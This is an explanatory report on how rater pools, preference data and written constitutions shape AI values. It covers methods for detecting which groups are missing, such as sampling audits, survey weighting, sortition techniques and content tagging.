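# Detecting whose perspectives are absent from the data that specifies AI values

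## How human judgments set a model's values, and how a group can be missing

A large language model generates text by predicting what is likely to follow a passage. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled way of behaving. They then use post-training to turn it into an assistant that answers some questions, declines others and keeps to a certain tone. Much of post-training relies on human judgments about what a good answer is. The people who supply those judgments are a small fraction of those who use the model or live with its effects, and some groups may have no part in them. Finding out which groups are absent requires knowing where judgments enter training and where they can be lost.

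### Where judgments enter

Judgments enter at four places: preference datasets, safety labels, red teams and constitutions.

A preference dataset is a collection of human choices between model answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a method that later developers adapted. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, the text a user enters. People who compare, score or label answers are called raters, and all the raters behind a dataset form its rater pool. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Finally, they adjusted the original model by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error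 procedure that makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Most reward models use a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a probability of one half that a rater prefers A, and if A's score is 1.1 higher, the probability is about 75%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that raters made. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) notes two limits that follow from the form of the data. A "chosen" answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and may still be bad. Developers have also often reduced preferences to a win or loss, even where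 raters marked their strength on an eight-point scale.

Safety labels are judgments about a single answer. The InstructGPT contractors recorded, yes or no, whether an answer gave harmful advice, denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. The DICES-350 dataset also contains safety labels, from 123 raters who each judged the same 350 items on a three-point scale. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed this dataset and one other.

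A red team is a group that tries to provoke harmful behaviour from a model so that its developer can correct it. Ouyang and colleagues suggested a version of this as future work, in which labelers would search for the model's worst behaviour, label it and add it to the training data. The examples a red team produces depend heavily on what its members consider harmful, because they won't produce examples of a harm that none of them thinks of.

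A constitution is a written list of principles that a developer trains a model to follow. In the original method, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model revises its answers to fit the principles, and a model also picks which of two answers fits them better. Those picks replace human choices in the preference dataset. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models after asking outside experts for comments. Claude uses it to write training data and rank possible responses. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have contributed text, staff from several departments approve changes, and many changes came from public feedback.

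AI judges have made written principles more important. According to Lambert, a human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. Companies still use human data and treat it as a competitive advantage, but when a model does the judging, the views of the few people who wrote its principles can shape every comparison it makes.

### One prompt, from two answers to a trained model

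*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies disagreement in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 answer pairs, each judged by four raters. In one case, the raters disagreed over two answers to a prompt asking for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. The first answer was that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the second listed some ways to do it.

Suppose three of the four raters preferred the refusal. A developer who follows standard practice takes the majority vote and stores one label, "refusal preferred". Combining many people's judgments into one label, score or principle is called aggregation. The stored label is the same as it would be if all four raters had agreed.

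If the reward model were trained on all four votes on this pair and nothing else, the best fit under the formula above would be a 75% preference for the refusal, a score gap of about 1.1. With only the majority label, the best fit is 100%. The formula approaches 100% only as the gap grows without limit, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Reinforcement learning then favours the refusal about as firmly as if nobody had dissented, and the finished assistant declines to list any methods.

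Keeping all the votes is not enough. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models with and without keeping all the votes, and in both cases the score gaps on divided pairs resembled those on agreed pairs. Their reward models that predict a spread of scores instead of a single number separated divided from agreed pairs better, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Divided pairs make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of a second dataset, HelpSteer2. Most of the disagreement, though, came from things like length, formatting or an ambiguous request. The researchers sorted a sample of the MultiPref cases by cause, allowing several causes per case, and found that length was a cause in 38% and safety refusals in 16%. A split vote is therefore weak evidence that a group's values are at stake.

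### Five kinds of absence

People who work with herding dogs might hold a distinct view on the pet question, regarding a sharp tug on the lead as normal and a blow as cruelty. Their view can go missing because recruiters never reach them, too few of them take part, no answer on offer expresses it, a quality filter removes them, or other raters outvote them. All but the first of these causes can leave a trace in the judgments, but the trace is often ambiguous, and developers often delete it.

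Some groups are missing because their members were **never recruited**. The target population is the set of people a pool of raters is supposed to represent, and the sampling frame is the set of people recruitment could have reached. The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, so a shepherd who does no online contract work was outside the frame. Other people are inside the frame but volunteer less often than their neighbours, a skew known as self-selection. Neither gap can be detected from the votes alone. Detecting it requires a record of who the raters were and outside information, such as a census.

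A group can be present among the raters but too small for its disagreement to be measured. If dog handlers make up 2% of a large pool and each pair goes to four raters at random, about 8% of pairs will have at least one handler, and about 0.2% will have two or more. Nearly every dissent by a handler is therefore a lone vote, which looks the same as a careless click. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method for telling carelessness from systematic disagreement, which follows lasting differences between people, but some items may have too few minority raters to tell the two apart. Weighting some people's judgments more than others' cannot supply the missing information. In the InstructGPT data, most comparisons went to a single contractor to save money, so even a lone dissent was usually impossible.

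**No option that expresses the view.** A handler who is shown a flat refusal and a list of punishments finds neither answer right but picks one anyway, and the dataset records an ordinary preference for it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, but if every candidate answer is secular, adding more raters cannot reveal that preference. The problem is widespread. The researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers written to express different values, and found wide variation within every country. They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. On average, a set of four answers sampled from one model included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one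 stressing economic and physical security 30% of the time. Someone who already knows which view is missing can detect the gap by checking the answers, but not from the votes. Written explanations from raters can also expose it.

**Quality filters can remove a group.** Online rating work attracts spammers who click through tasks for the pay, and developers often screen them out by looking for unusual answer patterns. Fleisig and colleagues tested three common filters on two datasets in which the spammers were already known. One filter averages a rater's agreement with every other rater. CrowdTruth is similar but gives less weight to disagreement on ambiguous items. MACE estimates the probability that a rater gives the true answer, which assumes that a true answer exists. All three often removed honest dissenters instead of spammers. The filters worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring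 2–4% of raters. Removing more than about 5% moved the average label away from the honest raters' average. In one of the two datasets, a survey of crowdworkers, no filter identified spammers more accurately than removing nobody.

This happens because the filters are designed to catch random answers. Most real spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always clicks the most popular answer can therefore score well, while a dog handler with a considered minority view scores badly. The deleted responses are the evidence of who is missing, but they are seldom kept. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that were still available with both several judgments per item and the responses of known spammers. Some filters remove questions instead of people. The original release of HelpSteer2, for example,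 left out the items on which raters disagreed most.

The handlers take part and pass the filter, but are **outvoted** three to one. The majority label hides their dissent. Individual votes would show it, but not who dissented unless the developer also recorded something about the raters. Only aggregated labels were available for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 until Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual ones with the creators' support. A group can also be outvoted when the public helps to draft a list of principles.

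### When an absence is a fault

Whether any of these absences is a fault depends on why the developer consulted raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, who may extend the designers' own judgment, supply evidence, or have the authority to decide.

Coyne also distinguishes a diverse pool, which contains a wide range of relevant differences, from a representative one, whose make-up roughly matches that of the population. Choosing one person from each of a hundred communities produces a diverse pool, but an unrepresentative one if the communities differ widely in size. A random sample of a hundred people is proportional on average, but it has about a 60% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 0.5% of the population.

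On the extension account, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case, so the pool of raters need not be diverse or proportional. Coyne would expect it to resemble the designers, and under this account dropping raters who diverge from them is sound quality control. Ouyang and colleagues come close to this position when they write that they are aligning to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The best argument for the account is that if the designers decide, someone is clearly responsible for the harm a model does. Companies also have a legitimate interest in how their products sound, which matters most on questions of style.

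The defence doesn't hold if the designers want the model to follow the community's sense of harm. The pool of raters must then reflect the community, and its likeness to the designers becomes a defect. A company that presents its raters as independent while screening them for agreement with its staff commits what Coyne calls misattribution. It keeps control while appearing to pass on part of the responsibility.

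The evidence account gives two answers because raters can be evidence of two things. One is a matter of fact, such as whether a tug on the lead injures a dog. Coyne asks for competent raters on factual questions, and for diverse ones when the question is what does harm, because people in a particular situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. Condorcet's jury theorem supports using many raters. If each is right with probability 0.6 and they err independently, a majority vote of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time. Raters who share a background may also share errors, in which case adding more of them helps much less.

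Whether the public finds a tug on the lead acceptable is a different question, and the natural pool for answering it is proportional, as in an opinion poll. Coyne allows that a few unusually good judges of public opinion could in principle replace that pool. For this question the three-to-one split is itself the finding, so keeping only the majority label discards evidence the developer paid for. The evidence account is strongest where a standard exists apart from the designers' wishes and they are no better placed than others to know it, as with a medication dose or a community's sense of what is offensive.

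On the authority account, raters resemble a small legislature. Their decisions bind the developer because of who the raters are, whether or not the decisions are correct. Coyne argues that, since nobody elected the raters, their authority rests on random selection, on representing the population, and on the developer's consent to be bound. This account requires groups to be represented in proportion to their size. Diversity may also matter, if a minority deserves some influence even when it is too small to earn a seat. The account best fits questions on which reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard gives an answer, such as whether an assistant should take sides in a political controversy. Leaving such questions to a few designers risks elitism and paternalism.

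Coyne argues that paid raters can hold authority over the company they answer to, just as governments create independent agencies with power over the government itself. The comparison holds only if the company leaves its raters independent, which it fails to do when it selects them for agreeing with its staff.

Authority also affects whether the process wronged the dog handlers. It did if recruiters never reached them or a filter removed them for dissenting. It may not have if they took part and lost a fair vote, since people commonly accept majority rule when they have other chances to win. A group that loses on every question has a stronger complaint.

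Coyne recommends splitting rating into separate questions and choosing raters for each. The pet prompt contains at least three: what hurts an animal, what the public accepts, and how an assistant should speak to its user. The same forty contractors might be adequate for the last question but unfit for the first two. Published instructions rarely make clear which question raters should answer. The InstructGPT raters had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that this leaves open whether they should apply company policy, their own judgment or community standards. An outside auditor who finds a group missing from such a pool is therefore also unsure whether its absence is a fault.

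## Comparing the raters with the people they stand for

A sampling audit compares the rater pool with the target population to find people whom recruiters never reached. It has five steps: find out who the raters were, decide whom they should stand for, compare each group's share of the pool with its share of the population, correct the shares by weighting, and state what remains unknown. Survey statisticians have worked this way for decades. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, which bring together members of the public picked by lot to advise on policy, have developed their own methods because they too depend on whoever agrees to take part.

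### Finding out who judged

An auditor needs at least a count of the raters by age, gender, country and language, but few published papers give one. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how few in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, using a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. In these tasks, people label, rate or write text for researchers. The papers appeared between 2018 and 2025 at the main venues for natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text.

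Authors reported how they recruited raters for 90.4% of tasks, more often than they reported any other detail, but it was enough to write that the raters were crowdworkers, students or the authors themselves. They reported raters' proficiency in the language being judged for only 24.0% of tasks, and mentioned training for 18.7%. They reported most demographic traits even less often. The table gives the share of tasks for which they reported each trait.

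| Trait of the raters | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The figures for education are misleading because the researchers counted education as reported whenever a paper described its raters as experts, and the share of tasks with expert raters nearly doubled between the two periods. Without those tasks, the figures drop to about 3% and 10%. Political orientation was reported in 15 of 2,667 tasks.

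The language model made mistakes, but on a test set of 72 tasks it agreed with the final human coding about as often as two human coders agreed with each other, and much more often on age and gender. The true rates for the whole field are probably lower than those in the table, because the researchers searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", which favoured papers that emphasise their raters. Some researchers may also have collected demographics without publishing them, so outsiders cannot use them.

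Papers on hate speech, bias and other subjective topics, where reporting matters most, mentioned demographics somewhat more often than the rest, but their reporting overall was no more complete. In 2022 the field's main association introduced a checklist that asks authors to reflect on their data, their annotation and its ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the proportion of relevant details that its authors had reported. The average score rose steadily until 2021, slightly in 2022 and then more slowly than before. They found no evidence that the checklist substantially improved reporting right away. The checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, since a similar one had come out in 2021. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

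A full record of who the raters were can quickly show which groups are missing. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce one as an example to follow, from a 2023 project by Haber and colleagues in which 14 people judged whether 15,000 online comments were attacks. Eleven of the raters were Indonesian and two were Malaysian. Ten were women and four were men. Eight were aged 18 to 29 and six were 30 to 39, so nobody aged 40 or over helped decide what counted as an attack.

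Less public information is available about the raters for commercial models than about those in the research papers above, and companies have been disclosing less over time. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) for answers to ten questions, including how the company hired, selected and prepared its raters. The only demographic details came from early papers. About 53% of the InstructGPT contractors were from Southeast Asia and 17% from the United States, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had a degree. Anthropic's raters in a 2022 paper all lived in the United States, 68% were White, and about 80% were 45 or younger.

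After that, developers published almost nothing about who their raters were. Meta described the tests that candidates had to pass to write example answers for Llama 2, but gave neither the number of raters nor their backgrounds. Google wrote that it considers gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but did not identify the projects. The documents for Gemma and Qwen did not cover hiring, and those for GPT-4 and GPT-5 added nothing to what OpenAI had published about InstructGPT. Chalkidis, whose survey runs to September 2025, attributes the decline partly to secrecy, but more to reports' focus on new capabilities and to the growing use of AI feedback in place of human ratings. OpenAI has published enough for an outsider to roughly audit the sampling of raters for InstructGPT, but not for GPT-5.

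### Why the records are thin

Many developers do not know who their raters are. *A hunt for the Snark* (Wang, 2023) summarises a study by Wang, Shivani Kapania and Alex Taylor that surveyed 44 machine-learning practitioners and interviewed 16. Most accepted that the diversity of raters affects the quality of a dataset, but few acted on it when recruiting. Many hired through outside platforms that told them little about the workers. They had short deadlines and tight budgets, and a more varied pool costs more to set up.

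Practitioners also often believed that their tasks had definite answers, so it should not matter who gave them. They treated disagreement as a sign of bad instructions or poor raters, and used training to reduce it. Practitioners who thought this way had no reason to record a rater's age or religion. The few who did try to recruit a wider range of people had trouble deciding which social categories were relevant and justifying the expense. The study is small and dates from about 2022, but its account fits the gaps that Kunilovskaya and colleagues later found.

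There are also serious reasons not to collect this information. A dataset curator interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) pointed out that in some countries it may be illegal to ask raters about some parts of their personal lives. Even where asking is legal, a leak could hurt people. A record that a rater is gay or belongs to a banned party is dangerous in some places, and the rater gains little from providing it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who want more reporting, also warn against pressing researchers to gather sensitive data that is unnecessary or unsafe.

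Removing names is not enough to keep raters anonymous, because a few ordinary traits can be enough to identify someone. In a pool of 40, there may be only one woman over 60 from a given country. Members of small groups are the easiest to identify this way, and these groups are also the easiest to overlook. Zhang and colleagues, who built a large preference dataset alongside their five-country survey, wanted data that nobody could trace to an individual, so they told raters not to put identifying details in their survey answers or prompts.

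The privacy objection is strongest against publishing each rater's profile next to that rater's votes. A sampling audit needs only totals, such as the number of raters over 60, and a developer can publish these while merging any category that contains only a handful of people. With totals alone, however, outsiders cannot check whether a group judged differently from the rest, because that requires a link between traits and votes. A trusted auditor could hold that link under the confidentiality rules that survey agencies already use. Developers could also ask only about traits plausibly connected to the question. Age and experience with animals might matter for the prompt about disciplining a pet, but sexual orientation probably would not.

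### Choosing the target population

A pool of raters can only be representative of a particular population, and the choice of population can decide the result of the audit. Suppose 30% of raters and 30% of a product's users are over 50, compared with 45% of the country's adults. The pool then has the right share of people over 50 to represent the users, but a third too few to represent the country.

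*Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) considers three answers to whose feedback on AI should count, one of which is users. Companies have records of what users do in real rather than staged situations. But these records don't show why people used the product or what happened afterwards, and outsiders struggle to reconstruct the records. Counting only users also leaves out people who avoid the product, perhaps because of the values the auditor is looking for, and people affected by someone else's use of it. For example, job applicants bear the consequences when an employer screens their applications with a model, but only the employer counts as a user.

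Researchers can instead recruit study participants or poll a sample of the public, which lets them control the questions and target a known population. But many academic studies recruit through an online platform at up to 10 dollars an hour, which Dai notes is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and nobody is sure how that rate affects who signs up. The choice between sampling users and sampling the public also matters. At a workshop in August 2026, the computer scientist Emma Pierson presented polls in which Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A pool that matched Claude's users perfectly could therefore still be unrepresentative of Americans' views.

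The widest approach is to let anyone report a problem, including applicants, neighbours of data centres and others whom a survey of users would miss. Open reporting can show that a concern exists, but it cannot measure how common the concern is or show that a group does not have it, which limits its use in a sampling audit. If 200 people complain, an auditor cannot tell what share of those affected they make up, or who stayed silent because they had never heard of the reporting form.

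The reason for consulting raters should determine which population they are compared with. If they have authority over a rule, as in one of the roles Coyne describes, the natural target is everyone the rule will bind. If they supply evidence about whether a product suits its customers, comparing them with the customers is enough. A developer should write down the target population before counting anyone, because otherwise it can pick whichever population its raters happen to resemble.

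Even when the target population is clearly defined, an auditor needs figures for it, and official figures are incomplete. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, point out that electoral registers and other government lists can leave out immigrants, homeless people, residents of informal settlements and non-voters. If the same people are missing from both the rater pool and the list, each group's share of the pool can match its share of the list perfectly, and the comparison won't reveal the absence. An auditor who suspects that a group such as handlers of herding dogs is missing may find no figures for it at all.

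### Comparing shares and weighting

Once both sets of shares are available, the comparison is a division. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, take the formula from survey research and apply it to raters:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the rater pool

A weight above 1 means the pool has too few people from the group, and a weight below 1 means it has too many. The weight both measures the gap and corrects for it.

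Eckman and colleagues illustrate this weighting with tweets that each have nine judgments, six from people who are slow to see offence and three from people who are quick to see it. The two types are equally common in their imagined population. The slow type makes up two thirds of the pool but half of the population, so its weight is 0.75, and the quick type's weight is 1.5. Only the ratio matters, so they multiply both weights by 4/3 to get 1 and 2. They then copy each judgment from the quick type once, which gives each tweet six judgments from each type.

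Copying adds no information, however. Twelve judgments, three of them duplicates, are worth less than twelve independent ones. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish puts a number on the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With equal weights, the effective size equals the number of raters. Here the weights add up to 12 and their squares to 18, so the effective size is 144/18, or 8, one less than the nine real judgments. Weighting makes the average opinion more faithful to the population but less precise.

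Weighting loses much more precision when a group is scarce among the raters. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but only 10 of 1,000 raters, or 1% of the pool. Each member then gets a weight of 10, and everyone else gets 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,818, so the effective sample is 1,000²/1,818, or about 550. The 1,000 weighted raters give about as much precision as 550 equally weighted ones.

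That figure describes the whole pool, but the group still has only ten raters. If six of them prefer an answer, the true share among the people they stand for could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%. Each of the ten now has as much influence as eleven ordinary raters, so careless ratings from one of them distort the results eleven times as much.

If nobody from a group took part, its share of the pool is zero, so the weighting formula divides by zero and gives no weight. An auditor can merge the group with a similar one, for example by counting people over 75 with those aged 65 to 74. The merged group has a weight, but using it assumes that the two groups judge alike, and the pool contains no evidence on whether they do.

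For weighting to reduce bias, the chosen traits must be related to the judgments, as Eckman and colleagues stress. Their simulation guaranteed this, since the two types differed only in their sensitivity to offence, and models they trained on the adjusted data tracked the population's views on offensive language more closely. Real traits may be unrelated to the judgments. If views on disciplining a dog depend on whether someone has worked with animals, and not on age, then weighting by age reduces precision without correcting any bias. Eckman and colleagues recommend starting from social science research on which traits affect both people's willingness to do rating work and the ratings they give.

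The comparison also depends on raters describing themselves truthfully, and some do not, especially when a particular answer qualifies them for paid work. False claims distort the data most for small groups. If 1% of applicants belong to a group and 2% of everyone else falsely claim to, about two thirds of the people who say they belong are impostors. Giving the group's ratings more weight would then amplify the impostors' ratings as if they were the group's views.

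Each group's share should be calculated from the judgments as well as from the list of people hired, because some raters do far more work than others. In Zhang and colleagues' dataset, the median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. If younger raters do more of the work, a pool with the right number of older people can still produce data with few of their judgments. Dropout can also change the shares. Members of citizens' assemblies often withdraw on or around the first day, which can unbalance a panel that was balanced when it was selected (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025, *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*). A count taken at recruitment would also miss dropout among raters.

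Even if a group of raters matches the public's demographics perfectly, its views can differ from the public's by chance. Spada and Peixoto report that the median citizens' assembly or similar panel has 40 members, the same number as the InstructGPT contractors. If 60% of the public favours a policy, random samples of 40 will usually show support between 45% and 75%. The InstructGPT contractors were not a random sample, so their margin of error was wider by an unknown amount.

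### Present in the pool, absent from the item

A group can have its proper share of the pool and no say on most of the items, because each item goes to only a few raters. If a group makes up a share p of a large pool and each item goes to k raters at random, then

chance that an item has no rater from the group = (1 − p)^k

If a group makes up 5% of the pool and each item gets five raters drawn at random, about 77% of items (0.95 to the fifth power) will have no rater from the group, even if an audit of the pool found nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of at least one member on an item, the developer would need 59 raters for it. For a group that makes up 1% of the pool, it would need 299.

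Nobody pays for 59 raters per item, but a developer can choose which raters judge which items instead of assigning them at random. With 10,000 items, five judgments per item and 1,000 raters, each rater would ordinarily judge 50 items. If 50 of the raters belong to the group and each judges 200 different items instead, every item gets a judgment from one member. The members then supply 20% of the judgments but make up 5% of the population, so each of their judgments needs a weight of 0.25 in any overall average. The developer learns what at least one member of the group thought about every item. This improves coverage more than certainty, because one person may be untypical and the same 50 people stand for the group throughout.

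This calculation requires only the group's share of the pool and the number of raters per item, but outsiders often don't have even the number of raters. According to Kunilovskaya and colleagues, authors reported it for 69% of tasks in 2018–2021 and 63% in 2022–2025.

### Combinations of traits

Most audits compare one trait at a time, so they can miss the complete absence of a group defined by two traits. Suppose a population is made up of young women, young men, older women and older men in equal numbers. A pool of ten older women and ten young men has the right share of women and the right share of young people, but no young women. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), which is about selecting decision-makers by lot, uses young women as its example of a group that single-trait quotas fail to protect.

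The number of combinations soon grows too large to check them all. Spada and Peixoto take four traits with five equally common categories each, plus gender with two. That makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2, or 1,250 combinations, so it takes at least 1,250 people to have just one person for each. If one trait includes a minority of 10%, the minimum doubles to 2,500. By the same reasoning, it is 25,000 for a minority of 1%.

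Someone has to choose which combinations of traits to check, and the audit can find absences only among those. Developers might pick age and gender because census figures are easy to get, even if religion or disability matters more to the raters' judgments. People outside the company are likely to know of combinations that its staff would not think of.

*Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) offers a test that does not require naming the groups. It measures how far apart any two people are on a set of recorded traits. For instance, a 30-year-old single woman with a low income is close to a 35-year-old married woman with a medium income, even though they fall into different categories. A person counts as represented if someone on the panel is close to them or, in stricter versions, if several people are.

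The test then checks whether any group could be better represented with only its fair share of seats. If a panel has ten seats for 1,000 people, any 200 of them are entitled to two. The panel fails if any group of 200 could choose two representatives who would represent every member of the group better than the whole existing panel does. A panel that passes is in the "core", a term from the theory of bargaining and voting.

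A plain lottery can produce panels that fail the test badly, especially when the population forms tight clusters and the draw misses one. Ebadian and Micha designed a lottery that gives everyone the same chance of selection while limiting how badly any resulting panel can fail. They also show how to estimate, in reasonable computing time, how far an existing panel is from passing, which is more useful to an auditor. The same check could run on a rater pool if the auditor had individual-level data on the target population, such as responses to a large survey. It would find a missing cluster that nobody had thought to name, as long as the data included the traits that set the cluster apart. The result also depends on how the auditor chooses to measure distance between people, including how many years' difference in age counts as much as a difference in religion.

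### Correcting for who volunteers

Self-selection is severe in citizens' assemblies. Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of 4% among cases where organisers reported one. Organisers usually respond with quotas for traits such as age and education, which set the total for each group but don't control how the traits are combined.

Flanigan and colleagues correct for differences in how likely each person is to volunteer. Suppose that people like Anna volunteer 1% of the time when invited and people like Ben 4% of the time. The ratio of Bens to Annas is then four times as high among the volunteers as among the people invited. The organiser can undo this by giving each Anna in the pool of volunteers four times each Ben's chance of being selected. In general, if q is a person's chance of volunteering, their chance of selection from the pool should be proportional to 1/q.

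Nobody observes q, the probability that an invited person accepts. Organisers know the traits of people who accepted, but not of those who didn't. If the pool contains few people without a degree, such people may be rare in the country, or they may be common but reluctant to take part. The pool alone doesn't show which. Flanigan and colleagues therefore add a high-quality survey of the general population, which shows how common each trait is, and the overall acceptance rate, which gives the average q.

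They assume that a person's chance of volunteering is a baseline multiplied by one factor for each trait:

q = baseline × factor for age × factor for education × factor for gender × ...

Each factor is the probability that nothing connected with that trait keeps the person away. A standard statistical method then finds the factors that best explain how the pool differs from the survey.

They tried this on Climate Assembly UK, a national panel of 110 people that met in 2020. The organisers wrote to 30,000 households with about 60,000 eligible members, and 1,715 people (2.9%) volunteered. The general population survey had 1,915 respondents. The estimates indicated that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to volunteer. The least likely volunteer in the pool had an estimated 0.78% chance of volunteering, and so would need 3.7 times the selection chance of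 someone with the average rate to offset the difference.

After the correction, the expected number of seats for people with any recorded trait was within one of their proportional share. Flanigan and colleagues also simulated the whole process on an artificial population built from the survey. Their method gave everyone a nearly equal chance of reaching the panel. Under the quota method in use at the time, some people had less than half of an equal chance, while others had 1.3 times an equal chance. People who belonged to several groups reluctant to take part were among those with a lower chance.

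Rater pools are harder to correct in this way because a labelling platform starts with people who already have an account, whereas an assembly starts with a random mailing that gives almost everyone some chance of an invitation. A shepherd who has never heard of the platform has a q of zero, so 1/q is undefined, just as no weight exists for a group without raters. Platforms have data on which registered workers take up a task and which ignore it, so they could correct for self-selection among those workers, but everyone outside the platform would remain unrepresented.

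### Traits that nobody measured

Every method so far adjusts for traits that someone recorded, and treats people who share those traits as interchangeable. Suppose that half of all young women trust public institutions and volunteer 5% of the time, while the other half distrust them and volunteer 1% of the time, and that nobody asks about trust. The correction gives all of them the same estimated chance of volunteering, 3%, and therefore the same weight. The weighted panel has the right proportion of young women, but five sixths of them trust institutions, compared with half of young women in the population.

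A larger sample does not help, because it reproduces the same five sixths more precisely. Higher pay might help, but it could also attract a different unrepresentative group. Spada and Peixoto cite interviews with people who turned down invitations. Their reasons included political alienation, a dislike of public meetings, a feeling of having nothing to contribute, and doubt that the panel would change anything. Censuses don't record these reasons, and people who hold some of them could easily have distinct views on how an AI model should treat authority or politics. Paid rating work also selects for traits such as patience with repetitive tasks and willingness to read disturbing material, and how these traits relate to values is largely unknown.

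Climate Assembly UK gives an idea of how large such a gap can be, because its organisers asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change. Only 4 of the 1,715 volunteers answered "not at all concerned", too few to fill the 6.5 of 110 seats that would have matched their share of the population. That works out to roughly one volunteer for every 900 unconcerned people who received a letter, compared with one for every 35 people invited overall. Flanigan and colleagues left this trait out of their main analysis for that reason, and wrote that the organisers should have sent far more letters.

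The panel would have looked sound without that one question, because age, gender, education and region all came out close to their proper shares after the correction. An auditor of raters can do the same by asking them a few questions about the subject they will judge, worded exactly as in a good national survey. For the pet prompt, one question might be whether it is ever acceptable to hit a dog. If the raters' answers still differ from the public's after weighting, then weighting on those traits left a skew. If the answers agree, the auditor has ruled out one hidden skew and should report which one, along with the share of invited people who took part, the groups that no available list covers and the traits that nobody asked about.

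## Checking the content of the data and the answers on offer

An auditor who knows nothing about the raters can still read the data they produced. The prompts show which subjects came up, the choices show what raters tended to favour, and the candidate answers show which views they could choose from. Many preference datasets are public even when details of their raters are not, so outsiders can do this too.

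### Tagging what the data is about

A dataset with no prompts about religion contains no judgments about religion, whoever the raters were. The simplest content audit is therefore to label each item by subject and count the labels. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) did this for cultural content in 5.6 million items from ten public datasets.

Command-A, a language model, tagged each item's subject area, the place it depends on and its cultural content. It also tagged the user's task in later training data. The cultural tags cover knowledge of customs, shared attitudes, behaviour in social situations, and stereotypes, with a general category for looser references such as prices in rupees. A question about what gift to bring to a wedding in Egypt counts as social behaviour, while "Tell me about Mount Everest" counts as having no cultural content.

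| Dataset | Use in training | Items with a cultural tag |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining on web text | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Examples of instructions and answers | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Alignment, with an AI model's preferences | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 0.8% |
| PRISM | Alignment, with human preferences | 50% |

PRISM differs from other datasets because its creators set out to collect varied views. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that these views came from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries.

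Sahu and colleagues write that cultural content shrinks at every stage of training, but their totals rise from 12% in the instruction set to 18% in the alignment set. Mathematics explains the difference, because it makes up 42% of the tagged items in the instruction set and 4% in the alignment set. Without it, the cultural shares are about 18% and 19%. Mathematics also makes up 89% of the reasoning set. The claim holds up better within a single subject such as the humanities and arts, where the cultural share falls from 88% in pretraining to 49% in the instruction set and 36% in the alignment set.

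The large drop after pretraining is harder to interpret. The researchers gave the model whole documents from the pretraining set but only users' prompts from the later ones, and a long web page has more room for a cultural reference than a one-line request. The pretraining sample was also unusually international, because the researchers took 10,000 documents from each language other than English, however rare the language is online.

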